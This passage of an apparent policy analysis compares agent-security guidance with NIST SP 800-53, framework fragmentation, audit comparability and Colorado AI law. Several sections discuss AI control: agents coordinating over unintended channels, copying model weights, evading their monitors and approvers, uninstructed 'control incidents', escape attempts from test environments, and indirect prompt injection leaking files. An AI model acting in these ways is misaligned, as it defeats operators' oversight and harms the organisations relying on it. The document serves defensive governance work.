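| Agent identity | Each agent has "its own unique keys or certificates" | Credential management, listed as an established practice | IA-9, identity of services and applications | More specific |
| Delegated permissions | "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains" | Access limited "to what is necessary to perform intended tasks" | AC-6, least privilege | Joint guidance partly new; US practices restate |
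| Human approval | "prior human approval" for high-impact actions | Executives involved in pausing and restarting work, as Johnson reports | AC-3(2), approval by two people | Extended |
| Action logs | Tool use logged "in a human-readable format" | A practice on collecting, retaining and analysing evidence | AU-3 and AU-12, content and generation of audit records | More specific |
| Reversal of actions | "versioning and rollback mechanisms" | Means to "rapidly block, contain, or terminate agent activity" | CP-10, recovery to a known state | Restated |
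| Communication between agents | Authentication of "all inter-agent and agent-to-service API calls" | Communication limited "to intended channels" | IA-9, and AC-4 on information flow | Extended |

A company could meet the identity control IA-9 by treating ten copies of a customer-service agent as one application with one credential. Under the joint guidance, each copy would need its own. The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of agents, regularly checking it against the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't in it. SP 800-53 already has a control for keeping an inventory of system components (CM-8), but it doesn't make being listed a condition of access. This addition is easy to test by starting an unregistered agent and checking whether the system denies it access.

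AC-3(2), the nearest existing control on human approval, is stricter than the guidance in one respect, because it requires two people to approve an action and the guidance requires one. It was designed mainly to stop a dishonest insider from acting alone. The guidance extends the duty to a different kind of actor by applying approval to a machine's decisions, as do IMDA's checkpoints before payments and permanent deletions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also say that designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval, but AC-3(2) already has the organisation choose them.

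The joint guidance also suggests that several agents could approve actions with moderate stakes, with a person joining them only when the stakes are high. This is in some tension with the US practices, which, Johnson reports, caution against relying solely on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. The two recommendations don't strictly contradict each other, since approving one action is a narrower task than monitoring an agent. But CISA and the NSA co-wrote both documents, and a company following both would have to decide for itself when a group of agents is an adequate check. Johnson also reports that the president of the AI evaluator METR told Congress in October 2026 that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch models under test, because people can't read that much data.

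AU-3 requires log records to show what happened, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome and who was involved. A tool call fits these headings, so logging it makes the existing requirement more specific. The joint guidance also recommends monitoring an agent's internal reasoning and flagging differences between what the agent states it intends to do and what it does. Ordinary software doesn't state intentions, so this part extends the older control. This monitoring also addresses a problem specific to agents. They can respond differently to the same prompt, so investigators can't rely on rerunning them to find out what happened. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners acknowledge that such logs are long, repetitive and hard to extract anything useful from.

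Agent-specific documents add the least on reversal. SP 800-53 already covers recovering to a known state, undoing failed transactions and keeping old configurations for rollback. But an agent's most troublesome actions often take effect outside the system, and restoring yesterday's version of the agent doesn't recall an email or recover a payment. The joint guidance mentions making tasks reversible after they finish, but doesn't explain how. The US practice is about stopping an agent, which limits further damage but doesn't undo what has already happened.

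Two recommendations under the heading of communication between agents need separate labels because they add to existing controls in different ways. The joint guidance recommends mutual authentication, in which both sides of a connection prove who they are. This recommendation makes IA-9 more specific by naming a method. Mutual authentication keeps out impostors but doesn't stop two genuine agents from cooperating on something their operator never intended. To address that problem, NIST, NSA and CISA recommend limiting agents to intended channels "to prevent unauthorized coordination". They also recommend mapping any channel through which an agent could copy a model's weights or run a model unmonitored. The US practices extend SP 800-53's controls on information flow and hidden channels to systems that may themselves look for a way around those controls.

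### A requirement that restates least privilege

The joint guidance describes a company that gives an agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts to manage purchasing. The company reviews those permissions only once, when it deploys the agent. An attacker then compromises a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

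The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call this "privilege compromise" and identify it as a "confused deputy" attack, in which someone with little access manipulates a program that has more. Their main remedy is the established one of limiting the agent's privileges to the minimum its task requires, even though the attack looks like a new problem that needs a new rule.

Suppose the same company already follows AC-6. The control covers users and also the processes that act on their behalf, which is a fair description of a purchasing agent. The company would therefore work through the following steps whether or not it had read the joint guidance:

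1. List what the agent's task requires: reading current contracts, writing to approved suppliers and drafting payments.
2. Remove everything else, including the ability to approve payments and change signed contracts.
3. Review the list regularly, as an enhancement to AC-6 requires, and remove access the agent no longer needs.

The attacker who took over the tool could then draft a fraudulent payment but not approve it. The same reviewed list of permissions would satisfy an auditor checking either document. The remedy restates AC-6, although the scenario may be valuable to a reader who had never considered that an agent needs limited access.

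Agents arguably need permissions that change from one step to the next, which a list reviewed every few months can't provide. The joint guidance's appendix recommends setting privileges for each sub-task and revoking elevated rights as soon as the sub-task ends. This is more specific than AC-6, because a company could have a sensible list of permissions and still leave all of them active all day. However, SP 800-53 has similar provisions elsewhere. AC-24 covers access decisions on each request, and an enhancement to the account management control covers privileges that change while a system runs.

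Separating the two duties resolves most of the disagreement. "Limit the agent to what its task requires" restates the older control, and "revoke elevated rights when each sub-task ends" makes that control more specific.

Repetition in the joint guidance also makes requirements harder to count. The agencies state the general limit in at least three places: the advice on identity, the advice on privileges and the appendix. A coder who treated each bullet point as a requirement would count one restated duty three times and understate the share of new requirements.

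In the US practices, NIST, NSA and CISA acknowledge the repetition more openly. They begin their recommendation on access with "Consistent with least privilege" and cite the matching outcome in the Cybersecurity Framework. They mention sensitive information, systems and tools only as examples of access, so these mentions add no duty.

### A requirement that adds something to check

The best candidate for a new duty is in the joint guidance's advice on third-party components, which says that developers and vendors should prevent agents from changing their own privileges, or from delegating without approval, unless there are "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains".

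A grant chain records how a permission passed from one holder to the next. Take an invented example. A finance manager authorises an agent to issue refunds of up to $500 until 6 p.m. The agent starts a second agent to check a customer's order and lets it read that order for ten minutes. The complete record would look like this:

| Granted by | Granted to | Permission | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
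| Finance manager | Refund agent | Issue refunds up to $500 | 6:00 p.m. |
| Refund agent | Order-checking agent | Read one customer's order | 2:10 p.m. |

To check the duty, an auditor can sample the permissions that agents are using, confirm that each has an expiry time, trace each one back through the record to a person, and try using a permission after it has expired. Each check has a clear pass or fail result. The duty also meets Koch and Wellbrock's four criteria, because the system can observe a grant as it happens, apply a fixed rule, refuse the grant before any harm occurs, and keep the record for later.

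To classify the requirement, it helps to split it into separate duties.

- Agents may not raise their own privileges. SP 800-53 already reserves this kind of function for authorised users, so the duty is restated.
- Delegated permissions must expire. SP 800-53 has an enhancement on access tokens, the digital passes that let one program use another, which includes limiting how long they last. The new duty makes this more specific by applying it to every permission an agent passes on.
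- A record must link each grant to the one before it. SP 800-53 has no direct counterpart.

The last classification is the most open to dispute. A cautious reader would say that the audit controls already require records of important events and the identities involved. On this view, an investigator could in theory reconstruct the chain if a company logged every grant, so the new duty only specifies how to arrange the log. A generous reader would reply that a company could log both grants in the example, but in two systems with different identifiers. It would then meet the audit controls but fail the new requirement, because it could not show that the order-checking agent was acting for the finance manager.

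The generous reader has the better argument here, because the joint guidance describes exactly this failure: several agents share a task, the logs are fragmented, and nobody can work out which decision caused the error. But the cautious reader's objection still affects the count. If "new" means that nothing in the baseline corresponds even loosely, the grant chain doesn't qualify, because it is a more specific version of an old duty, though the company has the same work to do either way.

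The sentence is either entirely new or not new at all when counted as one requirement, but splitting it into three duties makes it one-third new on the generous reading.

The requirement also has weaknesses. The agencies set no maximum period, so a permission that expires in ten years would still comply. The wording is also ambiguous, because it could mean that an agent may delegate without approval if it sets a timer and keeps a record, or that it always needs approval as well as the timer and record. Two auditors could therefore agree on how to test the records but disagree about whether the agent should have delegated at all.

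### Cautious and generous readings of all six

The same two readers would disagree on all six matters. Suppose the cautious reader accepts an older control as a counterpart whenever its general wording can apply to agents, while the generous reader accepts it only if an organisation that follows it in the usual way would already do what the new document asks.

| Matter | Cautious reader | Generous reader |
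|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | Restated | More specific |
| Delegated permissions | More specific | New |
| Human approval | Restated | Extended |
| Action logs | Restated | Extended |
| Reversal of actions | Restated | Extended |
| Communication between agents | Restated | Extended |

The number of new items barely changes, from none to one. Restatement changes much more, with the cautious reader finding five restated matters and the generous reader finding none. This is because SP 800-53 leaves many details for the organisation to fill in, such as which events to log and which actions need approval. Almost any document about agents can look redundant if its contents could fill the blanks in an existing control.

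The cautious reader is therefore too quick to find repetition. A company that left tool calls off its list of logged events would comply with the older control but fail the newer requirement, so the newer requirement makes the duty more specific. The generous reader is too quick to find novelty in the requirements on reversal, where the older controls already cover nearly everything the documents describe in checkable terms. Anyone publishing such a comparison should state how it treats blanks, because that rule affects the result more than any single label does.

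Some additions fall outside the six matters. The joint guidance recommends describing tools in a standard format "that avoids persuasive language", because agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions. SP 800-53 has nothing similar, since older software doesn't choose components based on their descriptions, but "persuasive" is hard to define precisely enough to audit. The guidance also recommends testing regularly whether an agent can get past its own safeguards, including its monitors and the people who approve its actions. The nearest older control is penetration testing (CA-8), but in the new test the agent itself acts as the attacker.

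At least one recommendation prompted by the recent escapes adds little to existing controls. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA encourage companies to work with independent external auditors. SP 800-53 already includes independent assessors, and the new recommendation is more specific only in asking for outsiders, since SP 800-53 lets an organisation use its own staff if they are sufficiently impartial. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily on a few small research organisations and should use established security firms, but the recommendation as written would allow either.

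### Incidents without an attacker

The strongest case for a new category concerns incidents, which Anthropic and Microsoft had asked NIST to define better. NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, security measures, or explicit or implicit policies. The agencies distinguish this from a cybersecurity incident because the AI system is the source of the incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a system or its information.

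The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident has two parts. The first covers events that endanger information or systems "without lawful authority", and the second covers violations of law, security policies and acceptable use policies. The table applies both definitions to three invented events.

| Event | SI control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent under test emails an outside programmer for help, which its operator assumed it would not do | Yes, if significant | Probably not, unless a written policy forbids it |
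| An agent breaks into another company's server to finish its task, without instruction | Yes | Yes |
| An agent leaks files because hidden text on a web page told it to | No | Yes |

The two definitions overlap, but neither contains the other. The last row covers indirect prompt injection, the threat that commenters worried about most. The agencies don't count it as a control incident because an attacker gave the instruction. A company that prepared only for control incidents would therefore miss the best-known attack on agents. If it prepared only for cybersecurity incidents, it could overlook an agent that exceeded its task without breaking a written rule.

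The agencies turn the definition into a duty by telling organisations to set indicators, criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near-misses. They cite two outcomes in the Cybersecurity Framework, on responding to risks and on categorising incidents. A company that already meets them would have a severity scale, but probably one based on stolen data and interrupted services. It would need to decide how to rate an agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment. The duty therefore extends an established practice to a new kind of event. An auditor can easily check whether the criteria exist, but checking their quality is harder because the agencies leave a common severity score to future work, and two companies could give the same escape very different scores.

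NIST is also working on the older guidance. In November 2026, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people from government, industry and universities. The report lists updating SP 800-61 as future work, along with possible new resources for companies that develop models. If NIST moves the control incident into SP 800-61, a later framework that uses the same definition will repeat existing guidance.

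## Effects of many frameworks on adoption and auditing

Overlap between frameworks burdens a company only when its staff have to compare the documents, gather the same evidence twice or deal with auditors who disagree. These burdens are the usual argument against fragmentation, where several bodies issue separate, partly overlapping frameworks for the same activity. A limited search found no study that measures them for AI agents, so the best evidence comes from cybersecurity and from federal regulation in general.

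### How fragmentation could matter

| Possible effect | How it would work | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Search costs | Staff read several frameworks to learn which ones apply and how they differ | Among similar companies, those facing more frameworks spend more hours on comparison before they change any control |
| Duplicated evidence | Auditors ask for the same facts in different formats | Auditors' request lists overlap, and staff hours fall once one auditor accepts another's results |
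| Delay | Companies wait to see which framework customers or regulators will favour | Companies postpone controls they have already budgeted for, then adopt them soon after one framework wins |
| Choice of the easiest framework | Companies pick the framework that requires the least change | Companies with weaker controls choose less demanding frameworks, or switch after failing an audit |
| Audits that nobody can compare | Frameworks use different thresholds, scopes and tests | Auditors who assess the same agent under different frameworks reach different verdicts |

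Most of these effects have a rival explanation that a study would need to rule out. A company with no money for AI controls also delays them, so the test for delay uses controls already in the budget. A company might choose a short framework because its agent can only read files, so a study of whether companies choose easier frameworks should compare companies with similar agents. Duplicated evidence is the easiest effect to check, since one company with two audits could compare the two request lists.

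### What the surveys measure

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics, reports that 60% of respondents in 2025 cited the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, as an influence on their companies' responsible AI practices. ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST AI RMF appeared in the results for the first time, at 36% and 33%. Only 12% reported no regulatory influence.

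Being influenced by a framework is much weaker than adopting it. A respondent who borrowed a checklist from NIST could give the same answer as one whose company follows the whole AI RMF. But the figures show that many organisations already work with several documents. The three percentages add up to 129%, and at most 88% of respondents can have cited any of the three, so at least a fifth must have cited two or more.

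Respondents named gaps in knowledge (59%), budget constraints (48%) and regulatory uncertainty (41%) as obstacles. IAPP's *A View from DC* traces the index's figures on governance jobs to a survey by McKinsey, a consulting firm that sells advice on AI. The figures on obstacles probably come from the same survey, because McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) reports almost the same result for knowledge and training gaps. The index and McKinsey's report should therefore count as one piece of evidence. McKinsey surveyed people responsible for or expert in AI governance, risk or investment at about 500 organisations between December 2025 and January 2026.

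Knowledge and training gaps rose from about 50% to nearly 60% in a year. The effort of searching through many frameworks could explain this rise, but so could the arrival of agents that staff had not yet learned to control. When McKinsey asked what stops organisations from fully scaling agents, nearly two-thirds named security and risk concerns, well ahead of regulatory uncertainty. This is some evidence that companies are not mainly waiting for one framework to become dominant, but it isn't conclusive because "regulatory uncertainty" includes both unsettled law and doubt about which voluntary framework to follow.

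The other recent surveys are harder to interpret:

- Grant Thornton, an accounting and advisory firm, asked nearly 1,000 business leaders to name up to three organisational factors behind AI underperformance or failure. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AI and governance issues*, 46% chose governance or compliance barriers, more than chose anything else. The answer fits a company with too many rules, and equally one with too little governance.
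- Schellman, which sells audits, found that nearly three-quarters of respondents thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, as CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* reports. Only 27% said their governance programme was fully mature. While frameworks differ, "an AI compliance audit" has no fixed meaning, and respondents may have had audits of very different difficulty in mind.
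- Small companies reported just 14% familiarity with most major standards in Gradient Flow's *2025 AI Governance Survey* (2025). Search costs should weigh most on them, since a framework takes as long to read at a company of 20 people as at one of 20,000. But they may also be unfamiliar with the standards because no customer has asked about them.

None of these results separates the effect of having many frameworks from the effects of other obstacles. A more useful survey would ask companies which frameworks they compared, how many hours that took and which controls they postponed as a result. It should also ask what working controls they have. In a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT audit and governance professionals, only 12% said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly.

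### Certification figures

Certificates would be better evidence of adoption than survey answers, because an outside body has to issue them. But Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), which summarises the number of certificates for 16 ISO standards, does not include ISO/IEC 42001. It lists 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard on information security.

At least one company held a certificate despite the missing line. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced one in November 2024 and completed its first follow-up audit a year later with no findings. That certificate covers four named services, so even a full count of certificates would not show how many AI systems they cover, let alone how many agents. A limited search found no reliable public total of certificates for ISO/IEC 42001 or for AIUC-1, the auditable standard written for agents.

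Certificates under the same standard can also differ in quality. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001. This should make their audits more consistent, but it won't help a buyer compare an ISO certificate with an AIUC-1 certificate.

### Conflicting federal security rules

The clearest measurement of conflicting requirements is in *Cybersecurity* (2020), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. GAO compared the security rules that four federal agencies impose on states that use their data. The agencies were the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the FBI, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the Social Security Administration (SSA).

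All four based their rules partly on NIST guidance. GAO examined 616 of the 1,682 controls and enhancements in the edition of SP 800-53 then in force. It chose the ones that leave a value for the organisation to fill in, such as the number of failed logins that locks an account.

| | CMS | FBI | IRS | SSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements compared | 281 | 118 | 220 | 61 |
| Value differs from at least one other agency's | 139 (49%) | 72 (61%) | 131 (60%) | 48 (79%) |
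| No other agency has the requirement | 54 (19%) | 24 (20%) | 5 (2%) | 3 (5%) |
| Does not fully address NIST's guidance | 26 (9%) | 63 (53%) | 22 (10%) | 30 (49%) |

GAO's headline range of 49% to 79% refers to the differing values, which it calls "conflicting parameters". The range covers only controls with a value to fill in, where differences are most likely, so the share across all the agencies' security rules would probably be lower.

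"Conflicting" is also a strong word for most of these differences. In each of GAO's seven examples, a state could satisfy all four agencies by following the strictest value. For instance, locking an account after three failed logins within two hours would satisfy every agency's rule on logins. The drawback is that the state must either apply one agency's strictest setting to everyone's data or run separate settings for each agency.

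State security chiefs said that the differences between agencies' rules took them more time and money. GAO surveyed 55 states and territories, including the District of Columbia, and 50 responded. Of the 46 that answered the question on costs, at least 34 reported moderate to very great increases in elapsed time, staff hours and spending on materials, software and equipment. These are the opinions of people who would like fewer rules, and GAO did not ask for a comparison with a state that faced only one agency.

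The report also gives good evidence of duplicated work. None of the four agencies had a policy for coordinating assessments with the others, and state officials said several agencies had asked for the same documents. The agencies spent about $45 million assessing states over three fiscal years.

By early 2026, GAO had closed 11 of its 12 recommendations as implemented. The SSA had removed most of the differences GAO found, and the FBI had removed a large number. IRS staff now check whether another federal agency's assessment can replace a full one of their own, and the SSA accepts outside assessments that match its own in scope and depth. GAO writes that these steps "may" or "potentially" reduce the burden on states, but gives no figure for hours saved. Half of the test for duplicated evidence is therefore met, because the requests overlapped, but nobody has shown how much time states save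 when agencies share results.

The finding about values applies well to AI agents. Four agencies started from much the same NIST guidance but set different numbers, because the catalogue left blanks that each agency filled in independently. Agent frameworks leave similar blanks, so building them all on SP 800-53 would not make them consistent. The evidence on cost applies less well, because a state that needs tax data must meet IRS requirements, whereas a company can decline a voluntary framework unless a customer, insurer or regulator insists on it.

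### What regulatory fragmentation costs firms

Economists have measured the cost of fragmented oversight across the whole US economy. In *Regulatory Fragmentation* (2025), Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova define it as several federal agencies overseeing a single issue. They built their measure from the *Federal Register*, the US government's daily record of proposed rules, final rules and notices:

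1. Software sorted the text from 1994 to 2019 into 100 topics, according to which words tend to appear together.
2. For each topic and year, the team calculated each agency's share of the words.
3. They turned the shares into a score between 0 (one agency writes everything) and almost 1 (many agencies write equal amounts).
4. They used companies' annual reports to work out how much each topic matters to each company.

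*fragmentation of a topic = 1 − the sum of each agency's squared share*

If one agency writes 75% of the text on a topic and another writes 25%, the score is 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²), or 0.375. A company's exposure is the average score of its topics, weighted by the space each takes up in its annual report. If a company devotes 60% of its report to that topic and 40% to one with a score of 0.9, its exposure is (0.6 × 0.375) + (0.4 × 0.9), or 0.585.

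The final dataset has 60,573 company-years, according to a 2026 summary by Kalmenovitz and colleagues. The table gives estimates from the December 2022 version of the study. Each estimate is the change associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in a company's exposure.

| Outcome in the following year | Associated change |
|---|---|
| Overheads relative to assets | Up by 3.8% of a standard deviation |
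| Productivity | Down by 3.2% of a standard deviation |
| Return on assets | Down by 4.7% to 5.0% of a standard deviation |
| New stock market listings among close competitors | 0.67 fewer |
| Number of close competitors | 6.1 fewer (the median company has 26) |

The overhead figure is about one cent per dollar of assets. Kalmenovitz and colleagues controlled for the amount of regulation and each company's size and range of business, and compared companies within the same industry and year, but the pattern is still a correlation. The measure shows how agencies divide up a topic but not whether their rules overlap. Two agencies could each write half the text on a topic and regulate entirely different companies.

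To separate inconsistency from duplication, Kalmenovitz and colleagues looked at topics on which agencies mostly publish joint documents, since agencies that write together are unlikely to contradict each other. The effects were weaker on those topics, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency costs companies more than redundancy does. But the estimate for overheads fell only from 0.545 to 0.432, leaving about four-fifths of the effect, so joint drafting may remove less of the cost than their conclusion implies.

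The sizes of these effects can't carry over to voluntary AI frameworks, because federal agencies can fine a company or block a transaction and OWASP can't. The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over, especially for small companies, which were more likely to leave an industry as fragmentation rose and would have the fewest staff to compare AI frameworks.

The study by Kalmenovitz and colleagues is least useful for predicting whether companies will choose the easiest framework. They considered whether companies gain from fragmentation by picking the most lenient regulator, and the higher costs they found suggest that any such gain is smaller than the burden. But a company often has little say over which federal agency regulates it, whereas it can choose freely among voluntary frameworks. Companies are therefore more likely to pick the easiest option for AI agents than they were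 in the study's data.

### How one agent can pass and fail

A hypothetical agent issues refunds. Its owner keeps the logs for five years and requires a person to approve any refund above $500. The table shows how the four federal agencies' real rules on keeping audit records, as listed by GAO, and two invented rules on approval apply to this agent.

| Rule | Agent's setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
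| FBI: keep audit records for 1 year | 5 years | Pass |
| SSA: keep them for 3 years, preferably 7 | 5 years | Pass |
| IRS: keep them for 7 years | 5 years | Fail |
| CMS: keep them for 10 years | 5 years | Fail |
| Framework A: a person approves refunds above $1,000 | $500 | Pass |
| Framework B: a person approves refunds above $100 | $500 | Fail |

The agent is the same in every row. If a framework let the organisation choose its own approval threshold, an auditor could check only whether the organisation follows its own policy, so an agent with a limit of $50,000 would do as well in the audit as one with a limit of $50.

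Auditors applying the same rule can also disagree about what proves compliance. Suppose reviewers reflexively approve whatever an agent proposes. An auditor who inspects only the approval screen would pass the agent, while one who checks the override rates and response times that IMDA suggests tracking could fail it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) would classify such an agent as one that handles whole tasks by itself, even if its software requires approvals.

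Test design can matter as much as thresholds. Galdon Clavell and colleagues examine published results on whether GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, reveals email addresses entered into its context. It revealed none when testers simply asked, 51% after one example of a model disclosing such data, and 84% after three examples.

Under a framework that required only the plain request, the model would get a perfect result. Averaging the three tests would give 45%. Their firm, Eticas, grades on the worst result and gives the model an E, its lowest grade. Its thresholds also depend on the kind of leak. The most severe rating starts at a leak rate of 60% for data that a user entered, but at 30% for data the model memorised in training, because users can't know that the model holds it.

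Each of these choices is defensible. But when an auditor publishes only "pass" or "E", readers may be unable to tell whether the result would meet their own framework's threshold. They can check if the auditor also reports that the logs go back five years, or that the model revealed 84% of addresses under the hardest test.

### Agent reliability profiles

A proposal by Hsu and colleagues would give banks a standard way to publish such facts. The non-profit MLCommons sponsors the work, and Hsu is a former acting head of the US agency that supervises national banks. Hsu and colleagues circulated the working draft for comment in September 2026.

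A profile describes one deployed agent, including its model, tools, credentials and accountable owner. Tests can disprove its claim that the agent works reliably within four stated limits.

- Autonomy: one of five tiers, from tools that only suggest to agents that act without approval at the time.
- Domain: the task, data, customers and jurisdiction. The draft lists 52 candidate uses in finance.
- Actions: which of 12 classes the agent may and may not perform, from reading data to moving funds and creating other agents.
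- Controls: the safeguards around the agent, drawn from a catalogue of 55.

The profile also records the strength of the evidence. At Level 1, the bank compiles its own documents and settings without running any tests. At Level 2, the bank tests the agent, and at Level 3, a qualified outside assessor does. Domain, actions, controls and autonomy each get a level, and the lowest is the agent's overall level. If an outside assessor has tested the first three but the bank has only a document about autonomy, the agent is at Level 1. This rule stops a bank from using strong evidence on one point to hide weak evidence on another.

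The same profile could go to the bank's board, a business partner and a supervisor. Hsu and colleagues argue that existing frameworks call for evidence about individual agents without specifying what that evidence should be. They write that the NIST AI RMF sets no metric or threshold, and that the EU AI Act requires human oversight without providing a scale of autonomy. A profile would supply the missing facts once, and each reader would judge them by its own rules. For the refund agent, the profile could list the five-year log and the $500 limit, and the IRS and the FBI could reach their different verdicts from it.

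This would reduce duplicated evidence but would not settle disagreements about thresholds. Hsu and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of controls to the bank and its regulators. A profile also leaves out fairness, explainability, data governance and the adequacy of cybersecurity, so a bank would still need separate evidence on them. The benefit is a forecast, like the reduction in documents that Butt and colleagues modelled for transport systems, until auditors use the method and someone measures how many hours it saves.

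Even two Level 3 profiles would not be fully comparable, because the assessor tests each agent in its own bank's environment. For comparisons between banks, Hsu and colleagues propose a separate benchmark with hidden tasks in a shared environment. Because this benchmark takes the agent out of the setting in which it works, they report its result separately from the assurance level. They acknowledge that the technical work on defining what such a benchmark should test is unfinished.

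The cost of outside testing would also limit adoption. Hsu and colleagues note that the US bank BNY has reported that 20,000 employees are building agents on its internal platform. Outside tests of each agent would be impractical at that scale. Under the proposal, an assessor could instead verify the platform's limits once, and every agent built on it would inherit the result. However, a single breach of those limits would void every profile that depends on them.

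### The case for many frameworks

Separate frameworks let publishers try different approaches, tailor rules to a sector and catch one another's mistakes. The evidence for these benefits is uneven.

The best-supported benefit of having many frameworks is that each can fit its sector. The IRS told GAO that its controls reflect legal limits on disclosing tax information, and GAO accepts that agencies may need different or stricter rules for the data they protect. A single set of values for all four agencies would have been too strict for some data or too loose for others.

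A further hint comes from Johnson and Naimi (2026), who gave healthcare agents written governance procedures in *When Agent Governance Helps* and measured how many simulated cases the agents completed correctly. On requests for insurers to approve treatment in advance, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 24% of cases without a procedure, 40% with a general one, and 68% with a specification drawn from each case's own policy and published standards. The general procedure did better on managing patients' care, at 56% against 40%.

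Each figure rests on 25 tasks, and Johnson and Naimi call their findings exploratory. The experiment compared instructions given to a model and measured whether it finished each case correctly. This supports the claim that the best rules can vary by task, but it can't show that each sector needs its own published framework.

There is less evidence for experimentation. Publishers do revise their work quickly, as IMDA did within four months, but variety produces learning only if someone tests which approach works and other publishers copy it. None of the four frameworks that Khoo and colleagues compared had undergone a formal evaluation.

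Additional frameworks can cover threats that a single framework omits. In Nguyen and colleagues' scores, the other 15 frameworks together cover 62 threats that OWASP does not. A company benefits only if it reads more than one framework, which brings back the effort of searching through them.

A company may also find it harder to influence several publishers than one. Kalmenovitz and colleagues found that companies spent less on lobbying as their exposure to fragmentation rose, which they attribute to companies not knowing where to direct their efforts. The same might apply to a vendor that wants its agent identity system written into every framework, the risk Wallsten and Lam raised about NIST. However, lower lobbying spending is only indirect evidence of better rules. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* describes another possible benefit. It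 reports that fragmented oversight deters marginal company takeovers but also acts as a screen. Both findings concern binding regulation, so they are at most suggestive for voluntary frameworks.

These benefits come from deliberate differences between frameworks, while much of the cost comes from accidental ones. GAO asked agencies to document why a requirement had to differ from the others. The FBI and the IRS had recorded reasons for their unique requirements, but the SSA could not produce the document that mapped its controls to NIST's. Publishers of agent frameworks could do the same by citing the shared control, stating the value they set for it and explaining any difference. An auditor could then reuse the evidence, and a company could see whether keeping logs for ten years protects something that keeping them for three does not.

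## Effects on laws and regulators

Lawmakers and regulators often rely on voluntary frameworks instead of writing detailed technical rules. A company can then face legal or commercial consequences for ignoring a framework that its publisher meant as advice. This happens in at least five ways.

| Route | How it works | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Reference in a statute | The law creates a duty and uses a framework to judge whether a company has met it | Colorado's 2024 AI Act, for companies' risk programmes |
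| Legal defence | A company accused of a violation can avoid liability partly by showing that it followed a framework | Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026 |
| Harmonised standard | Authorities presume that a company following an officially listed European standard meets the legal requirements it covers | The European edition of ISO 13485, on quality management for medical devices |
| Procurement | A buyer makes a framework a condition of the contract | US Defense Department contractors that hold certain sensitive information must follow NIST's SP 800-171 |
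| Supervisory guidance | Examiners compare a company's practices with published guidance | US bank regulators' guidance on model risk |

The burden of proof depends on how the law uses the framework. A company that claims a legal defence normally has to show that it followed the framework. If it follows a harmonised standard, an authority that thinks it has broken the law has to show why. In procurement, a buyer can require a framework without a new law, because a supplier that refuses loses the contract. Dhiman reports that US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat the voluntary NIST AI RMF as an expected baseline.

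### Colorado's two frameworks

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), known as the Colorado AI Act, aimed to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems, meaning those that make, or are a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people. It included both a reference to AI governance frameworks and a legal defence.

Companies using such systems would have needed a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" one of the following:

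- the latest version of the NIST AI RMF
- ISO/IEC 42001
- another nationally or internationally recognised framework at least as strict as the Act
- a framework chosen by the state's attorney general

The company's size, its AI systems and the sensitivity of its data also counted, so the Act didn't require anyone to follow a framework line by line.

The defence was harder to use. A company had to discover and correct a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or an internal review. It also had to comply with both the NIST AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an alternative that met the same conditions as before. A company that followed only the AI RMF could have relied on it to justify its risk programme, but on a literal reading would not have qualified for the defence. The Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the official summary,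 leaves out this difference and mentions only compliance with "a" recognised framework.

A company claiming the defence had to prove that it complied. For ISO/IEC 42001, it could at least have shown a certificate. The AI RMF has no certification and sets no thresholds, so it is unclear what would have proved compliance.

The rule for alternative frameworks matters to any publisher hoping that lawmakers will recognise its work. A new agent framework might require expiry times and grant chains for every delegated permission but contain nothing on discrimination. It would add something to SP 800-53 but fail Colorado's test because it omits the Act's main subject. A framework that merely restated every duty in the Act could pass, because passing depended on overlap with the law rather than novelty. For the defence, the Act applied this test only to alternatives, so the two named frameworks didn't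 have to pass it.

No company used the defence. The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June. After a federal lawsuit challenged the law, the attorney general confirmed that he would not enforce it while its replacement was pending, according to Lowenstein Sandler. The governor signed the replacement on 14 May 2026, and Morrison Foerster (2026) concludes that the original Act will never take effect. Colorado's experience shows which frameworks legislators were willing to name, but not whether naming them changed what companies did.

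### What replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated technology that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, finance, insurance, health care or essential government services. From 1 January 2027, a company using such technology must:

- tell people before using it in a decision about them
- explain the technology's role within 30 days of an adverse decision
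- let people correct inaccurate personal data, and offer human review "to the extent commercially reasonable"
- keep records showing compliance for at least three years

Developers must give these companies documentation on intended uses, training data and known limitations.

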